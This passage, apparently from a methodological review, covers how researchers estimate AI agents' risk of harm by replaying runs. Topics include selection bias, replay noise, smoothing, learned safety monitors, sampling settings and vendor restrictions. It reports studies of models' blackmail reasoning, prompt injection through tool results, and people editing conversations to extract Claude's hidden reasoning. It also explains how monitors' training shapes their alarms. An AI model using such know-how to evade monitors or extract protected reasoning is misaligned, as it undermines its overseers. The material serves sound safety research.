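One remedy is to draw the same curves for harmless runs. After the first choice, the average risk is 0.408 in the five-choice agent's harmful runs and 0.275 in its harmless ones. The gap between the two averages at any point equals Var(r) / [r₀(1 − r₀)], the share of the initial uncertainty resolved by then. It is 13 percent after one choice and 43 percent after three. The gap shows when outcomes are settled on average, but researchers still need individual curves to see whether this happens in jumps.

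Harmful and harmless runs have to be weighted by how often each occurs. Bogdan and colleagues used one correct and one incorrect solution per mathematics problem. If we similarly took one harmful and one harmless run of the five-choice agent, the unweighted average risk would climb from 0.32 to 0.5. Weighting the harmful runs by 0.317 and the harmless ones by 0.683 keeps the average flat.

The groups of runs being compared should also come from the same agent. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether models could find and repair the decisive mistake in an agent's failed run. The agents handled refunds, recalls and damage reports for a simulated online shop. In one test, a supervising model watched 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones without knowing how they would end. The two groups had a similar mix of tasks, but 18 of the 25 successes came from a model that produced none of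 the failures. A difference between the groups could therefore reflect that model's style rather than the cause of failure.

Canale and Soulis also used replays to select the runs. They replayed each candidate five times from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and kept a failed run only if at most one replay succeeded. This suits their purpose, because a repair is easier to measure when the agent would otherwise almost always fail. But the failure curves for these runs would be close to 1 from the replay point on. A reader might wrongly conclude that the agents' failures are settled early, because the selection removed many of the runs in which they were not.

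Selecting runs by how they end makes the average curve slope, and an unselected sample avoids this. Macar and colleagues did not select runs by outcome in their résumé study, so the rises and falls in the chance of an interview should cancel out on average. They did choose prompts with varied decisions, but this is harmless because it affects only the starting probability.

For rare harms, an unselected sample may contain no harmful runs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, suggest oversampling situations in which misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias. Their experiments at OpenAI show that predictions are less accurate without the correction. They took random ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. This method correctly predicted whether a type of prohibited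 content would become more or less common 92 percent of the time, among types whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. A set of prompts chosen because they had previously caused misbehaviour was right only 54 percent of the time.

### Text the agent did not write

A prefix can also contain text that the agent would not have produced in that situation. Researchers often insert such text deliberately to find out what it causes. The replays then measure that effect, but not the agent's risk in actual use.

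In their study of misleading hints, Macar and colleagues measured how hinted reasoning affects a model that has not seen the hint. Selecting runs by their answer complicates this causal question. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 20 percent of the time without a hint and 30 percent of the time with a hint toward it. If researchers moved an unselected sample of hinted reasoning into the unhinted prompt, the average curve would rise from 20 to at most about 30 percent, assuming the reasoning settles the answer. If they chose a run because it gave the hinted answer, its curve would have to climb to nearly 100 percent, and most of that climb would come from the choice of run. The curves for unhinted runs that gave the same answer would also climb, so comparing the hinted runs with them would show what the hint added.

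In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which users revealed a task bit by bit, replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's later messages and had the model regenerate its later replies. In 63.7 percent of 237 conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. This suggests that a model's own replies can contribute to its failures, but a real user might have responded differently to "Acknowledged". The researchers had also selected conversations with poor results. Where the score was either right or wrong, every selected conversation had failed, so an edit could not lower the score. In 2,973 conversations without this selection, replacing all the earlier replies raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

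Shah distinguishes five ways to intervene in an agent's run: resampling an action from the unchanged model, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, and swapping the model. Only resampling gives a point on the agent's own risk curve. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) adopts these five but rejects deleting a step, because the agent would continue from a history unlike any it normally encounters.

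Models may react differently to text written by others than to their own. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into the blackmail reasoning, the model ignored them in 24.5 percent of cases. It ignored sentences sampled from itself at the same point in 11.4 percent of cases, and sentences it had written in other runs in 27.6 percent. Text from the right model can therefore still be off-policy if it comes from the wrong context.

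Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 reasoning that argued against its harmless preferences, such as preferring independent games to blockbusters. The model returned to its usual preference 48.6 percent of the time, often without saying, when asked, that the reasoning was not its own. A risk curve built on inserted harmful reasoning could therefore be too low, because the model may abandon a plan it would have followed if it had developed the plan itself.

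Small formatting changes can also matter. In one test, the software that reloaded the transcripts had added hidden tags, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that the text was not its own. Removing the tags considerably changed how often models disowned the text. An agent can therefore fail to recognize its own run if the replay software alters the prefix.

Foreign prefixes do not always cause large errors. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's responses to conversations begun by GPT-5.2 with its responses to conversations it had begun itself. The rates of misbehaviour differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the test environment and the real one caused larger errors, including one by a factor of 21. However, these were averages over many chats in which the model wrote only the next response. In an agent's run, a small difference in one action can change everything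 the agent sees afterwards.

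## False jumps from few replays and lost jumps from smoothing

Each point on a measured risk curve is the share of replays that ended in harm. Because the number of replays is limited, neighbouring points can differ by chance even if the agent's risk is the same at both, and with few replays these differences look like jumps. Smoothing removes many of these false jumps, but it can also flatten a real jump or turn a slope into a series of steps.

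### How large the noise is

Count a replay as 1 if it ends in harm and as 0 if it doesn't. If the true risk is r, the average of these values is r, and their variance, the average squared distance from that average, is

r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r)

The variances of independent replays add up, so the number of harmful endings among S replays has a variance of S × r(1 − r). Dividing that number by S gives the estimated risk and divides the variance by S². The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate, is therefore

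SE = √(r(1 − r) / S)

At a risk of 0.5 with 20 replays, the standard error of the estimated risk is 0.11. The difference between two neighbouring estimates contains the errors of both, so its variance is twice as large and its standard error is 0.16. Halving either standard error takes four times as many replays.

Suppose the true risk is 0.5 at all 200 cut points of a run. The table shows how many of the 199 pairs of neighbouring estimates would by chance differ by at least 0.30.

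| Replays per cut point | Standard error of one estimate | Standard error of a difference | Expected false jumps of 0.30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 16 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | less than 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.05 | practically 0 |

With 20 replays, about 8 percent of the pairs differ this much, so the curve has about 16 apparent jumps even though the risk never changed during the run.

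The noise is smaller when the risk is near 0 or 1. At a risk of 0.95, the standard error of a difference between two sets of 20 replays is 0.07. Since the curve of a harmful run has to end at 1, it may look more jagged in the middle than towards the end from noise alone.

Points where every replay fails can make repeated measurements look more reliable than they are. Shen and colleagues measured the chance of success twice at 30 points in their coding agent's failed runs, using eight replays each time. The median difference between the two estimates was zero, but at 15 of the points every replay failed both times. At the other 15, the estimates differed by 0.12 on average and by up to 0.38.

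If no replay ends in harm, the estimated risk is 0 and the formula gives a standard error of 0, which is wrong because the agent could still have a small risk. Shen and colleagues had the same problem when estimating the chance of success, because they wanted to find the point after which a run was practically lost. They used an upper confidence limit instead, and accepted such a point only if the chance of success was below 0.15 with 95 percent confidence. Twenty-four replays met this standard if none succeeded, but not if one did.

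### Why finer cuts produce more false jumps

The more cut points a curve has, the more pairs of neighbouring points can differ by chance. With 20 replays per cut point and a constant risk of 0.5, a curve with 20 cut points has one or two false jumps of at least 0.30, one with 200 has 16, and one with 2,000 has about 160. The largest false jump also grows, typically from 0.35 with 20 cut points to 0.45 with 200 and 0.55 with 2,000.

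Real changes in risk between neighboring points get smaller as resampling gets finer, because their expected sum of squares in an on-policy run stays at r₀(1 − r₀), where r₀ is the starting risk. That sum is at most 0.25. With S replays per point, noise adds about 2r(1 − r)/S for every pair of neighboring points. At a risk of 0.5 with 20 replays, that is 0.025 per pair, or about 5 over 199 pairs. Noise then contributes at least about 20 times as much to the expected sum as the real changes do.

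Finer cuts usually also mean fewer replays at each cut point. A budget of 4,000 replays allows 200 at each of 20 cut points, 20 at each of 200, or 2 at each of 2,000. With 2 replays, each estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the true risk is 0.5 at every cut point, 62 percent of neighbouring pairs of estimates still differ by at least 0.5.

The same arithmetic applies to published curves. Bogdan and colleagues used 100 replays per sentence on mathematics solutions averaging 144 sentences. If the true probability of a correct answer stayed at 0.5 throughout such a solution, the estimates for about one pair of neighbouring sentences would still differ by 0.20 or more. Ko and colleagues used 64 replays per token and looked for falls of at least 0.18. Where the true probability stays near 0.5, chance produces such a fall at about 2 percent of tokens.

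Rules that select the first point above a threshold have a similar problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested for breakthroughs in mathematics solutions by two small models, with four replays per cut point. A breakthrough required at least three correct replays at one cut point and again at the next. If the true success rate is 0.5, four replays include at least three successes 31 percent of the time. With ten cut points on a flat curve at that rate, this rule would produce a false breakthrough in about half of all runs. Bulut therefore added four more replays in ambiguous cases, which removed six breakthroughs and added one.

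Replay settings can also cause false jumps, and running more replays doesn't remove them. Bulut allowed each replay only 1,024 tokens of further reasoning, and success often rose once the rest of the solution fit within that limit. When Bulut compared the replays with fresh attempts of the same total length, only one of 178 model-problem pairs still had a breakthrough that fresh attempts could not match.

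Choosing the largest jump on a noisy curve also exaggerates its size, since a jump is more likely to be the largest if chance has increased it. Shen and colleagues first ran eight replays at widely spaced points, then raised the number to 32 on both sides of the largest drop in success. In 34 of 47 runs, that drop shrank so much that another drop, measured with fewer replays, became the largest.

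They also simulated the whole procedure on curves where they knew the location of the largest drop. It used an average of 276 replays per run, but found the exact location only 28 percent of the time and came within three agent actions of it 47 percent of the time. It did better on cliffs than on erosion, where several small drops are close in size.

### How noise makes a jump look gradual

Noise has the opposite effect on some single-number summaries of a curve's shape. Suppose the risk is 0.2 for the first half of a run and 0.8 for the second, and we measure it with 16 replays at each of 51 cut points. The only real change is the jump of 0.6. The other 49 differences between neighbouring cut points are noise, but their sizes average 0.11 and add up to about 5.5.

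Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use one such measure to distinguish jumps from gradual change. It would be 0.02 for the exact curve, close to the value for a single jump among 50 changes. For the raw estimates it would be about 0.55, and a flat curve at 0.5 would score about 0.63. They also measure directness, the distance between the first and last values divided by the sum of all changes. This would fall from 1 for the exact curve to about 0.1 for the raw estimates, as if the agent had changed its mind many times.

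False drops also make cliffs look like erosion, so Shen and colleagues classify failures using a fitted curve that never rises. This method identified the right shape for 92 percent of 2,000 artificial curves, compared with 49 percent when using the raw changes.

The remaining errors were mostly cliffs misclassified as erosion. This happened to 21 percent of the artificial cliffs in one group, while only 1 percent of the artificial erosions were misclassified as cliffs. Some of the 30 real failures classified as erosion may therefore have been cliffs.

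### How noise falls with more replays

*Forking Fast*, published in August 2026, has the most detailed measurements of replay noise. Bigelow and colleagues used 100 multiple-choice questions from tinyMMLU, a short version of a common knowledge test. They cut the answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token. They cut those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size, at every sentence because its answers are much longer. The reference curves used 200 replays for each likely next token, and the whole dataset totaled 1.77 billion tokens. An AI agent called Silico did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

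For two questions, they ran 1,000 replays, split them into separate groups and compared the groups' curves. All the groups started from the same prefixes, so any difference between their curves was noise. Noise that falls as 1/√S forms a straight line with a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −0.49 for these two questions and −0.48 for both models on all 100 questions.

The result suggests that the fluctuations in earlier curves were mostly sampling noise. As the number of replays grew, the curves became smooth except at forking points. If the models had been sensitive to every token, the fluctuations would have remained. However, even with 1,000 replays, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of about 0.02 at a risk of 0.5. Real changes of 0.01 per token would be too small to detect individually, though 50 of them in the same direction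 would change the risk by 0.5.

Bigelow and colleagues count replays per likely next token, while most other experiments count them per cut point, so these numbers are not directly comparable. With S replays per token and two equally likely tokens, the estimate is at least as precise as one from 2S ordinary replays. The curves are therefore more precise where the model is undecided about the next token.

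### Recovering a curve from fewer replays

Bigelow and colleagues also developed a way to approximate the reference curves with fewer replays. It has three parts.

The first is change point detection, which looks for positions where the distribution of answers shifts. The PELT algorithm divides the curve into segments and treats the distribution within each segment as constant. Adding segments always improves the fit, even if they only follow noise, so PELT subtracts a penalty for each additional segment and keeps a split only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty.

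Suppose a risk curve has ten cut points with 20 replays each, and 20 of the 100 replays in the first half end in harm, compared with 60 of the 100 in the second. Splitting the curve in the middle raises the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the segments fit the results, by 17. If the counts were 40 and 45 instead, the gain would be only 0.3. With a penalty of 5, the algorithm would split the curve in the first case but not in the second.

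The second part pools neighbouring replays within each segment. The estimate at a cut point becomes an average of the results around it, weighted by a bell-shaped curve so that the nearest results count most. If the neighbours of a point with 20 replays add as much information as 60 more replays would, the point's standard error halves. The average never includes replays from the other side of a change point, so it should not blur a jump that the first part has found.

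The third part, cross-validation, chooses the penalty, the width of the bell curve and the way of measuring fit. With 20 replays per position, the program makes five groups of four. It fits the curve to four of the groups, checks how well the result predicts the fifth, and repeats this with each group left out in turn. Settings that follow the noise too closely or smooth away real changes predict the left-out replays badly.

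For Llama with a cut at every token, smoothing 5 replays per position was as accurate as using 22 times as many replays without smoothing. The factor fell to 7.3 with 30 replays and 1.6 with 100. For the reasoning model, the factors were lower, at 4.9, 3.1 and 1.1 for the same numbers of replays. Its cut points were whole sentences apart, so neighbouring points may have been less alike.

Smoothing also changes how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between cut points and replays. Unsmoothed curves were more accurate overall with more replays at each of fewer cut points, but once the curves were smoothed, spacing made little difference to overall accuracy. Wide spacing still caused large errors near forking points, because smoothing can't locate a jump within a gap that has no replays.

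### Where the method fails

How much smoothing helped near forking points depended on their size. Bigelow and colleagues defined a forking point as a place where the distribution of answers changes by more than a chosen threshold, and they examined the ten tokens on either side. Smoothing helped at a threshold of 0.10 but gave no advantage at 0.15, and at 0.20 the smoothed curve was slightly worse than the raw one. Only 35 questions had forks above 0.15, and only 21 had forks above 0.20.

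Part of smoothing's advantage at the lowest threshold may come from forks that don't exist. At a true probability of 0.5, two neighbouring estimates with 200 ordinary replays each differ by more than 0.10 about 4 percent of the time. Some of the smaller forks in the reference curves could therefore be noise, and smoothing works well where the true curve is flat. This would be a serious weakness for studying harm, where the largest jumps matter most.

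The method's 90 percent credible intervals are also too narrow. On the two questions used for development, they contained the true value only 48 to 64 percent of the time. Bigelow and colleagues recommend using only the estimates. A reader who counted a jump wherever the shaded bands on either side didn't overlap would count too many.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for agents, since Bigelow and colleagues tested it only on short answers to multiple-choice questions. An agent's run with 20 tool calls has few neighbouring cut points to pool. Each call can also bring new information that changes the risk considerably, so the neighbours may not be similar enough to average.

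### Shapes that come from the fit

Every smoothing method assumes something about the curve. Averaging with bell-shaped weights assumes that neighbouring risks are similar, so it turns jumps into slopes. If the risk jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and the weights have a standard deviation of five cut points, the smoothed curve takes about 20 cut points to rise, and its largest change between neighbouring points is about 0.05.

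Constant segments have the opposite effect and add false jumps. Suppose the risk rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 over 100 cut points. A fit with four equal segments shows levels of about 0.28, 0.43, 0.58 and 0.73, with three jumps of 0.15 between them. More replays wouldn't remove these jumps unless the program also used more segments.

Bigelow and colleagues saw both effects when they removed parts of their method. Without change point detection, the average error over all positions barely increased, but forks blurred. In one example from the reasoning model, the error was 0.272 without detection and 0.009 with it. When they kept the segments but made each one flat, gradual drift became a series of jumps, and the average error for Llama rose by only 0.002. A low average error therefore doesn't show that a smoothed curve has the right shape.

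Software can change these assumptions without warning. Bigelow and colleagues found that *ruptures*, a widely used library for change point detection, replaced their measure of fit with its default unless they defined theirs in a particular way. The program still finished normally but found a different number of segments.

Bigelow and colleagues found that the change point model in *Forking Paths*, whose segments can slope, produced many false change points on curves that barely moved, because it rescaled each curve and made tiny fluctuations look large. They adjusted the model's noise setting by hand and added random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 to the curves. The share of runs with an abrupt change therefore depends partly on these choices. They also found similar numbers of change points with 10 to 20 replays as with 30. The counts were therefore fairly stable, but they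 could still be wrong, since the smaller samples were part of the larger one and went through the same model.

A fitted curve that can move in only one direction hides recoveries. On 33 of the 47 curves that Shen and colleagues measured, the raw chance of success rose by at least 0.25 between two neighbouring points. They consider only two of these rises real. In one, two of eight replays succeeded from the first point and all eight succeeded from the next, ten actions later, but the fitted curve is flat between those points.

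Even this rise could be chance, because the 47 curves contain more than a thousand neighbouring pairs of points. If both points in a pair have a true probability of 0.5 and eight replays each, the second will have at least six more successes than the first about 0.2 percent of the time. Such a rise is less likely in the many pairs that lie near zero or have more replays.

The one-directional fit can also produce a cliff on a flat curve. When Shen and colleagues applied it to artificial flat curves, 71 percent counted as having cliffs. The fit had turned noise into a few tiny drops, and one of them often made up more than half of the total drop. A separate check on the size of the drop detected one on only 3 percent of these curves. The largest drop's share of the total is therefore meaningless unless the curve has fallen by more than noise can explain.

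### Learned risk scores

Replays take a lot of compute, so some researchers train a model to estimate risk from the prefix alone. Its estimates can be plotted like a risk curve, but the shape depends partly on how they trained the model.

*TRACES* (Li, Li et al., 2026) trained a monitor on agent runs labelled only as safe or unsafe overall. The monitor reads the internal activations of a separate language model as that model processes the run, and produces a risk score after each of the agent's actions. Training pushes scores towards 0 in safe runs and towards 1 in unsafe runs, but in unsafe runs it gives early scores little or no weight and later ones more. If the weight began rising 20 percent of the way through a run and rose evenly to the end, it would reach half its final value at 60 percent. Training also penalises the monitor if a later score in an unsafe run does not exceed an earlier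 one by a set margin.

These rules favour scores that rise during unsafe runs, whether gradually or in a jump. In one example, the score rose sharply at the sixth action, when the agent had begun to use sensitive account information but had not yet created an unauthorised payment. This rise could be a useful early warning, but it isn't evidence that the agent's chance of causing harm jumped at that moment, because nobody reran the agent from that point.

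When Li and colleagues removed the rule about later prefixes, a measure of how well early scores separated unsafe runs from safe ones fell from 77.9 to 74.3 out of 100. The rule therefore helps the monitor rank runs, but a monitor can rank runs correctly even if it gets every run's curve wrong. In ATBench, one of their datasets, 497 of 1,000 runs are unsafe, so a monitor trained on it could also greatly overstate the risk of an agent that rarely causes harm.

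Two of the same researchers also worked on *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor that favours the opposite shape. After every turn, it decides whether to let a group of agents continue or raise an alarm. The first stage of training used pairs of prefixes that differed by a single turn, which was labelled as the decisive error. The correct response was "continue" for the prefix without that turn and "alarm" for the prefix with it. This trains the monitor to change its verdict abruptly, even if the agents' chance of failure rises slowly.

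Some of the labels came from errors that Zhang and colleagues had inserted, and others from language models that read failed runs and voted on the decisive turn. The models' labels may not match any change in risk. When Shen and colleagues ran at least 16 replays on each side of 95 places that language models had marked as the first mistake, the measured chance of success did not fall at 64 and fell by 0.2 or more at only four. With so few replays, a real drop of 0.1 could easily have been missed, but large drops at most of these places are unlikely.

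## Which settings match a deployed agent

To estimate a deployed agent's risk, researchers have to run the replays at that agent's temperature. No granularity matches the agent better than another, because researchers can cut a run at any token, sentence or tool call without changing what the agent would have done.

### The deployment configuration

Temperature is one of many settings that affect what an agent does. The deployment configuration also includes top-p, top-k, the model version, the system prompt, the tools and the systems those tools act on. For current models, it includes reasoning effort as well, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts.

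Effort is easy to get wrong because its default differs between models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that doesn't set effort runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Claude Fable 5.2. Effort can also change which actions an agent takes. In a coding product at higher effort levels, Anthropic saw Fable 5.2 start more agents to review its own work, which Fable 5.1 had not done on the same tasks.

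Lin and colleagues build the configuration into the definition of their measurement. The inputs of their search program, BOA, are the model, the decoding settings, the prompt, the environment, a judge that labels runs as safe or unsafe, and a likelihood budget ε. It reports a safety score:

S = total probability of the safe runs / total probability of all runs

Both totals include only runs that are likely enough. A fixed cutoff would exclude almost every long run, because each additional token makes a run less probable. Lin and colleagues therefore take the average probability of the first n tokens, over sampled runs with at least n tokens. They exclude a run of n tokens if its probability is less than ε times this average.

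The five-choice agent, which does harm if at least three of its five choices are risky, shows how much the safety score depends on ε. If each choice is one token, the average probability of a sampled run at T = 1 is (0.4² + 0.6²)⁵ = 0.038. With ε = 0.1, every possible run passes the cutoff, and the score is 0.68, or one minus the starting risk of 0.32. With ε = 0.5, runs with four or five risky choices are excluded, and the score rises to 0.75. With ε = 1, only runs with at most one risky choice remain, so the score is 1 even though the agent does harm in almost a third of its runs.

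BOA explores the possible runs as a tree. It adds text in chunks of four tokens, trying up to ten different chunks at each point. It first spreads its effort over many branches, then favours those that look most likely to become unsafe. When a branch contains a complete tool call, BOA executes the call and starts a new tree from the result. The score at each point is the average of the scores that follow it, weighted by probability. Lin and colleagues do not plot a risk curve, but one minus the score at each point along a branch would therefore give one, although it would leave out the runs that the budget excludes.

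The four-token chunk size is a compromise between how finely BOA can search and how far it gets into an agent's turn. An agent often writes hundreds of tokens before a tool call. If the judge had to assess every token, BOA would use up its ten minutes per prompt before the agent called a tool. With four-token chunks, a turn of 400 tokens takes 100 rounds of judging instead of 400, but BOA can abandon an unpromising branch only at the end of a chunk.

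Lin and colleagues tested two Llama-3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models at their default temperature (0.6 for Llama, 0.7 for Qwen), top-p and top-k. They chose 72 prompts from an agent safety test. Under greedy decoding, all four models had behaved safely on some of these prompts, all had behaved unsafely on others, and they had differed on the rest. BOA found unsafe runs for some prompts where the greedy run had been safe. Even on the prompts where all four greedy runs had been safe, the larger Llama model's average safety score was only 0.88.

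That score does not necessarily mean that 12 percent of this agent's runs would be unsafe. Lin and colleagues describe the score in their experiments as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labelled safe, without mentioning probabilities. If the runs were not weighted by probability, the score would make the agent look more dangerous than it is, because BOA deliberately explores unsafe branches. The search may also have been shallow. It generated an average of 1,100 tokens per prompt for the larger Llama model, and BOA tests each point in the tree with five 100-token continuations, so two points could have used 1,000 of those tokens.

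A further test shows why replays need the deployed system prompt. In seven tasks, a tool result contained hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent. The smaller Llama model had a safety score of 0.40 with no defence. Its score rose to 0.83 when Lin and colleagues added an explicit warning not to trust such instructions, but fell to 0.33 when they used a more general safety reminder instead. The rise is large, but the fall could be chance with so few tasks.

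### Why tool calls are useful cut points

An agent affects the outside world only when a program executes one of its tool calls, and developers can intervene before the call runs. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI added an automatic review to its service for running agents, in which a model approves or denies tool requests based on the intent of the conversation and the risk. A cut point after the agent writes a call but before the call runs gives the risk when this decision is made.

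The benefit of denying the call is that risk minus the risk that remains after the denial. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder, and 80 percent of replays from that point end in harm. After a denial, the agent might give up or look for another way to delete the folder. If 50 percent of replays still end in harm when the tool returns a denial, blocking the call lowers the risk by 30 percentage points. Researchers need this second set of replays to tell whether a jump in risk at a tool call is a good place to intervene.

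Cuts at tool calls suit a developer who wants to know when to stop an agent. A researcher who wants to know which thought led to the call needs cuts within the reasoning, and for many current models only the vendor can make those cuts.

### Which sampling settings vendors allow

Vendors have fixed the temperature for many of the newest closed models. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* lists the models that return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and every other Claude model released since Opus 4.7. Since the API version dated October 21, 2026, setting even the default values causes an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model's defaults as a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99.

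This makes it easy to match the deployed agent, because replays automatically use the same sampling settings. It also rules out experiments on the effect of temperature, including greedy replays. Researchers can still vary the temperature of some older Claude models, but only through an older version of the interface and with thinking switched off. An agent without thinking may behave differently from the one they want to study.

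Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse performance, particularly in mathematics and other complex reasoning. A low-temperature risk curve for a Gemini 3 model could partly reflect replays that got stuck in a loop. Beginning with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k set in a request, and future model generations are due to return an error instead. *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove all three settings from their requests.

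A temperature setting that is silently ignored can mislead researchers more than one that causes an error. If they replayed a Gemini 3.6 Flash agent at what they believed were T = 0 and T = 1, they would get the same curve twice, apart from noise, and might conclude that the agent's risk doesn't depend on temperature. Researchers can check for this by sending the same short request many times at T = 0. If the answers vary as much as they do at T = 1, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

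OpenAI let developers set GPT-5.4's temperature or top-p only if its reasoning effort was "none". OpenAI still offers that level for GPT-6.1 Terra, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only levels from low to max for the more capable Astra. If the rule for GPT-5.4 still applies, developers can change Terra's temperature only by turning off its reasoning, and they can't change Astra's at all.

| Model | Temperature, top-p and top-k | Reasoning effort |
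|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic sets them | low to max, default high |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google ignores requested values | default medium |
| GPT-6 Astra | probably not adjustable | low to max |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | probably adjustable only without reasoning | none to max, default medium |
| Open-weight models | whoever runs the model chooses | depends on the model |

The last row needs the most care because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at any temperature, so researchers can't infer what a particular deployment uses from a recommended value. Defaults also vary between models. The Llama models that Lin and colleagues tested have a default temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, while the Qwen models have a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20. EmpirioLabs, which hosts open models, runs Google's Gemma 4 at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of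 0.95 unless the customer asks for something else.

If a company ran the five-choice agent at T = 1 and an auditor replayed it at T = 0.6, the auditor would find a starting risk of 0.22 instead of 0.32. The auditor therefore needs the settings from the company's own software or logs.

### Where outsiders can restart a closed model

Restarting a model in the middle of its own text requires prefilling, which means sending the model the first part of that text and having it continue. Anthropic's models have not supported prefilling since Claude 4.6. Claude Opus 4.5, which Wang, Mahajan and colleagues used in their tests of inserted reasoning, is one of the last that support it. Google introduced the same restriction along with its new temperature rules, and a request now fails if it ends with text in the model's role.

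If researchers pasted the beginning of a reply into a user message and asked the model to complete it, the model would process that text as the user's writing, which could change how it continues.

A cut within the reasoning is even harder, because outsiders don't have the text. Anthropic returns the reasoning in encrypted form, with a readable summary if the developer asks for one. A different model writes this summary, so it can't replace the original in a prefix. Developers have to send the encrypted blocks back unchanged and in their original order when they return a tool's result. Google's Gemini 3 models also use encrypted records to keep track of their reasoning between requests.

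Outsiders can still make two useful cuts per tool call if they run the tools on their own computers. The first is just before the model begins its turn. The second is after the model has written the call, when outsiders can rerun the tool and send the new result. A run with 20 tool calls therefore has about 40 cut points. These cuts separate the agent's contribution to a change in risk from the tool's, but they can't show where in the agent's reasoning a jump happened.

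Anthropic has also restricted what researchers can do to the text before a cut. *Preserved thinking* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that people had edited earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning, which they could then use to train other models. The interface now checks that the system prompt, the tools and all messages before a block of reasoning have not changed since Claude produced it. The check applies to all accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since August 31, 2026 for four other recent models.

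An ordinary replay passes this check because it leaves the prefix unchanged. Researchers can also give the agent a different result for its latest tool call, since all the reasoning came before it. But if they change the result of the third call and keep the agent's reasoning from the fourth call onwards, the request fails. They can have the affected reasoning removed instead, but the agent then continues without a record of why it made those calls.

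The same loss can happen without an error message. For Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. If a company gives an outside auditor the complete records of a harmful run and the auditor replays them from an unlinked account, the interface drops the old reasoning and the request still succeeds. If the agent had formed a harmful plan in its reasoning but not yet acted on it, the replays would start without the plan, and the measured risk could be far too low.

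Changing models can have the same effect. Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.2, so replaying a Fable run on Opus changes both the model and the information it has. An optional setting on some platforms lists the blocks the interface dropped. Anthropic advises developers to replay stored conversations through the account that produced them.

Because of these restrictions, most outside researchers can make only coarse curves for closed models. They can make finer curves for open-weight models, where they can read the reasoning, cut it at any token and choose every sampling setting. But a fine curve from an open model doesn't show what happens inside a closed model's turn. The tic-tac-toe experiments with o3 and GPT-5 suggest that even two models from the same company can differ.

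### Resampling one response or replaying the rest of the run

Researchers who match every model setting can still measure the wrong quantity if they stop each continuation too early. In Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay*, the guide to a program for rerunning agents, resampling a turn means sending the same request again and saving the model's next response, without executing any tools. Replaying from a turn means letting the agent continue with working tools until the session ends.

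Suppose an agent is cleaning up a folder. In 10 percent of its next responses, it deletes important files straight away. In the other 90 percent, it first lists the files, and in a third of those cases it deletes the important ones later. Resampling only the next response gives a risk of 0.10, while replaying the rest of the run gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.40. A curve made from single responses would also jump later than the actual risk curve, because it would rise only when the harmful call was about to happen.

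Resampling is still useful for measuring how consistent the agent's next action is. It cannot damage anything, and it uses far fewer resources than replaying the rest of the run, which requires an environment for the agent to act on.

### Restoring the environment

To replay a run from a given turn, Dreadnode's program cuts off the transcript just before the latest tool results. It makes a separate copy of the working folder and restores the files to their state at that turn, using snapshots it saved whenever it detected a change. It then sends the original tool results to the agent and lets the agent continue. Because each replay has its own copy of the folder, many can run in parallel. Dreadnode describes this feature as experimental.

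Shen and colleagues instead rerun the recorded commands in a fresh container. This can restore a program that the agent had started in the background, but it works only if the commands give the same results again. Snapshots avoid this problem, but they restore only files.

A missing program could create a false jump in the risk curve. Suppose the agent starts a test server at its twelfth tool call and relies on it from then on. In replays that begin before that call, the agent starts the server itself. In replays that begin after the call, the transcript describes a running server, but the environment has none. The agent's next commands fail, and it might respond by changing settings it would otherwise have left alone. The risk curve would then rise at the twelfth call, although starting the server had not made the original agent any more dangerous.

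Neither method can undo effects outside the restored environment. Dreadnode mentions network requests and commands that change external systems. If an agent emailed a supplier in the recorded run, the supplier already has that email when a replay starts from an earlier step. Each replay may send another, and by the fiftieth the supplier may have replied or blocked the sender. The replays would no longer be independent, and a harmful replay could hurt real people.

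Researchers usually need simulated versions of email accounts, payment systems and other outside services. These can differ from the real services, and in the study by Williams and colleagues, those differences caused more error than using conversations begun by another model.

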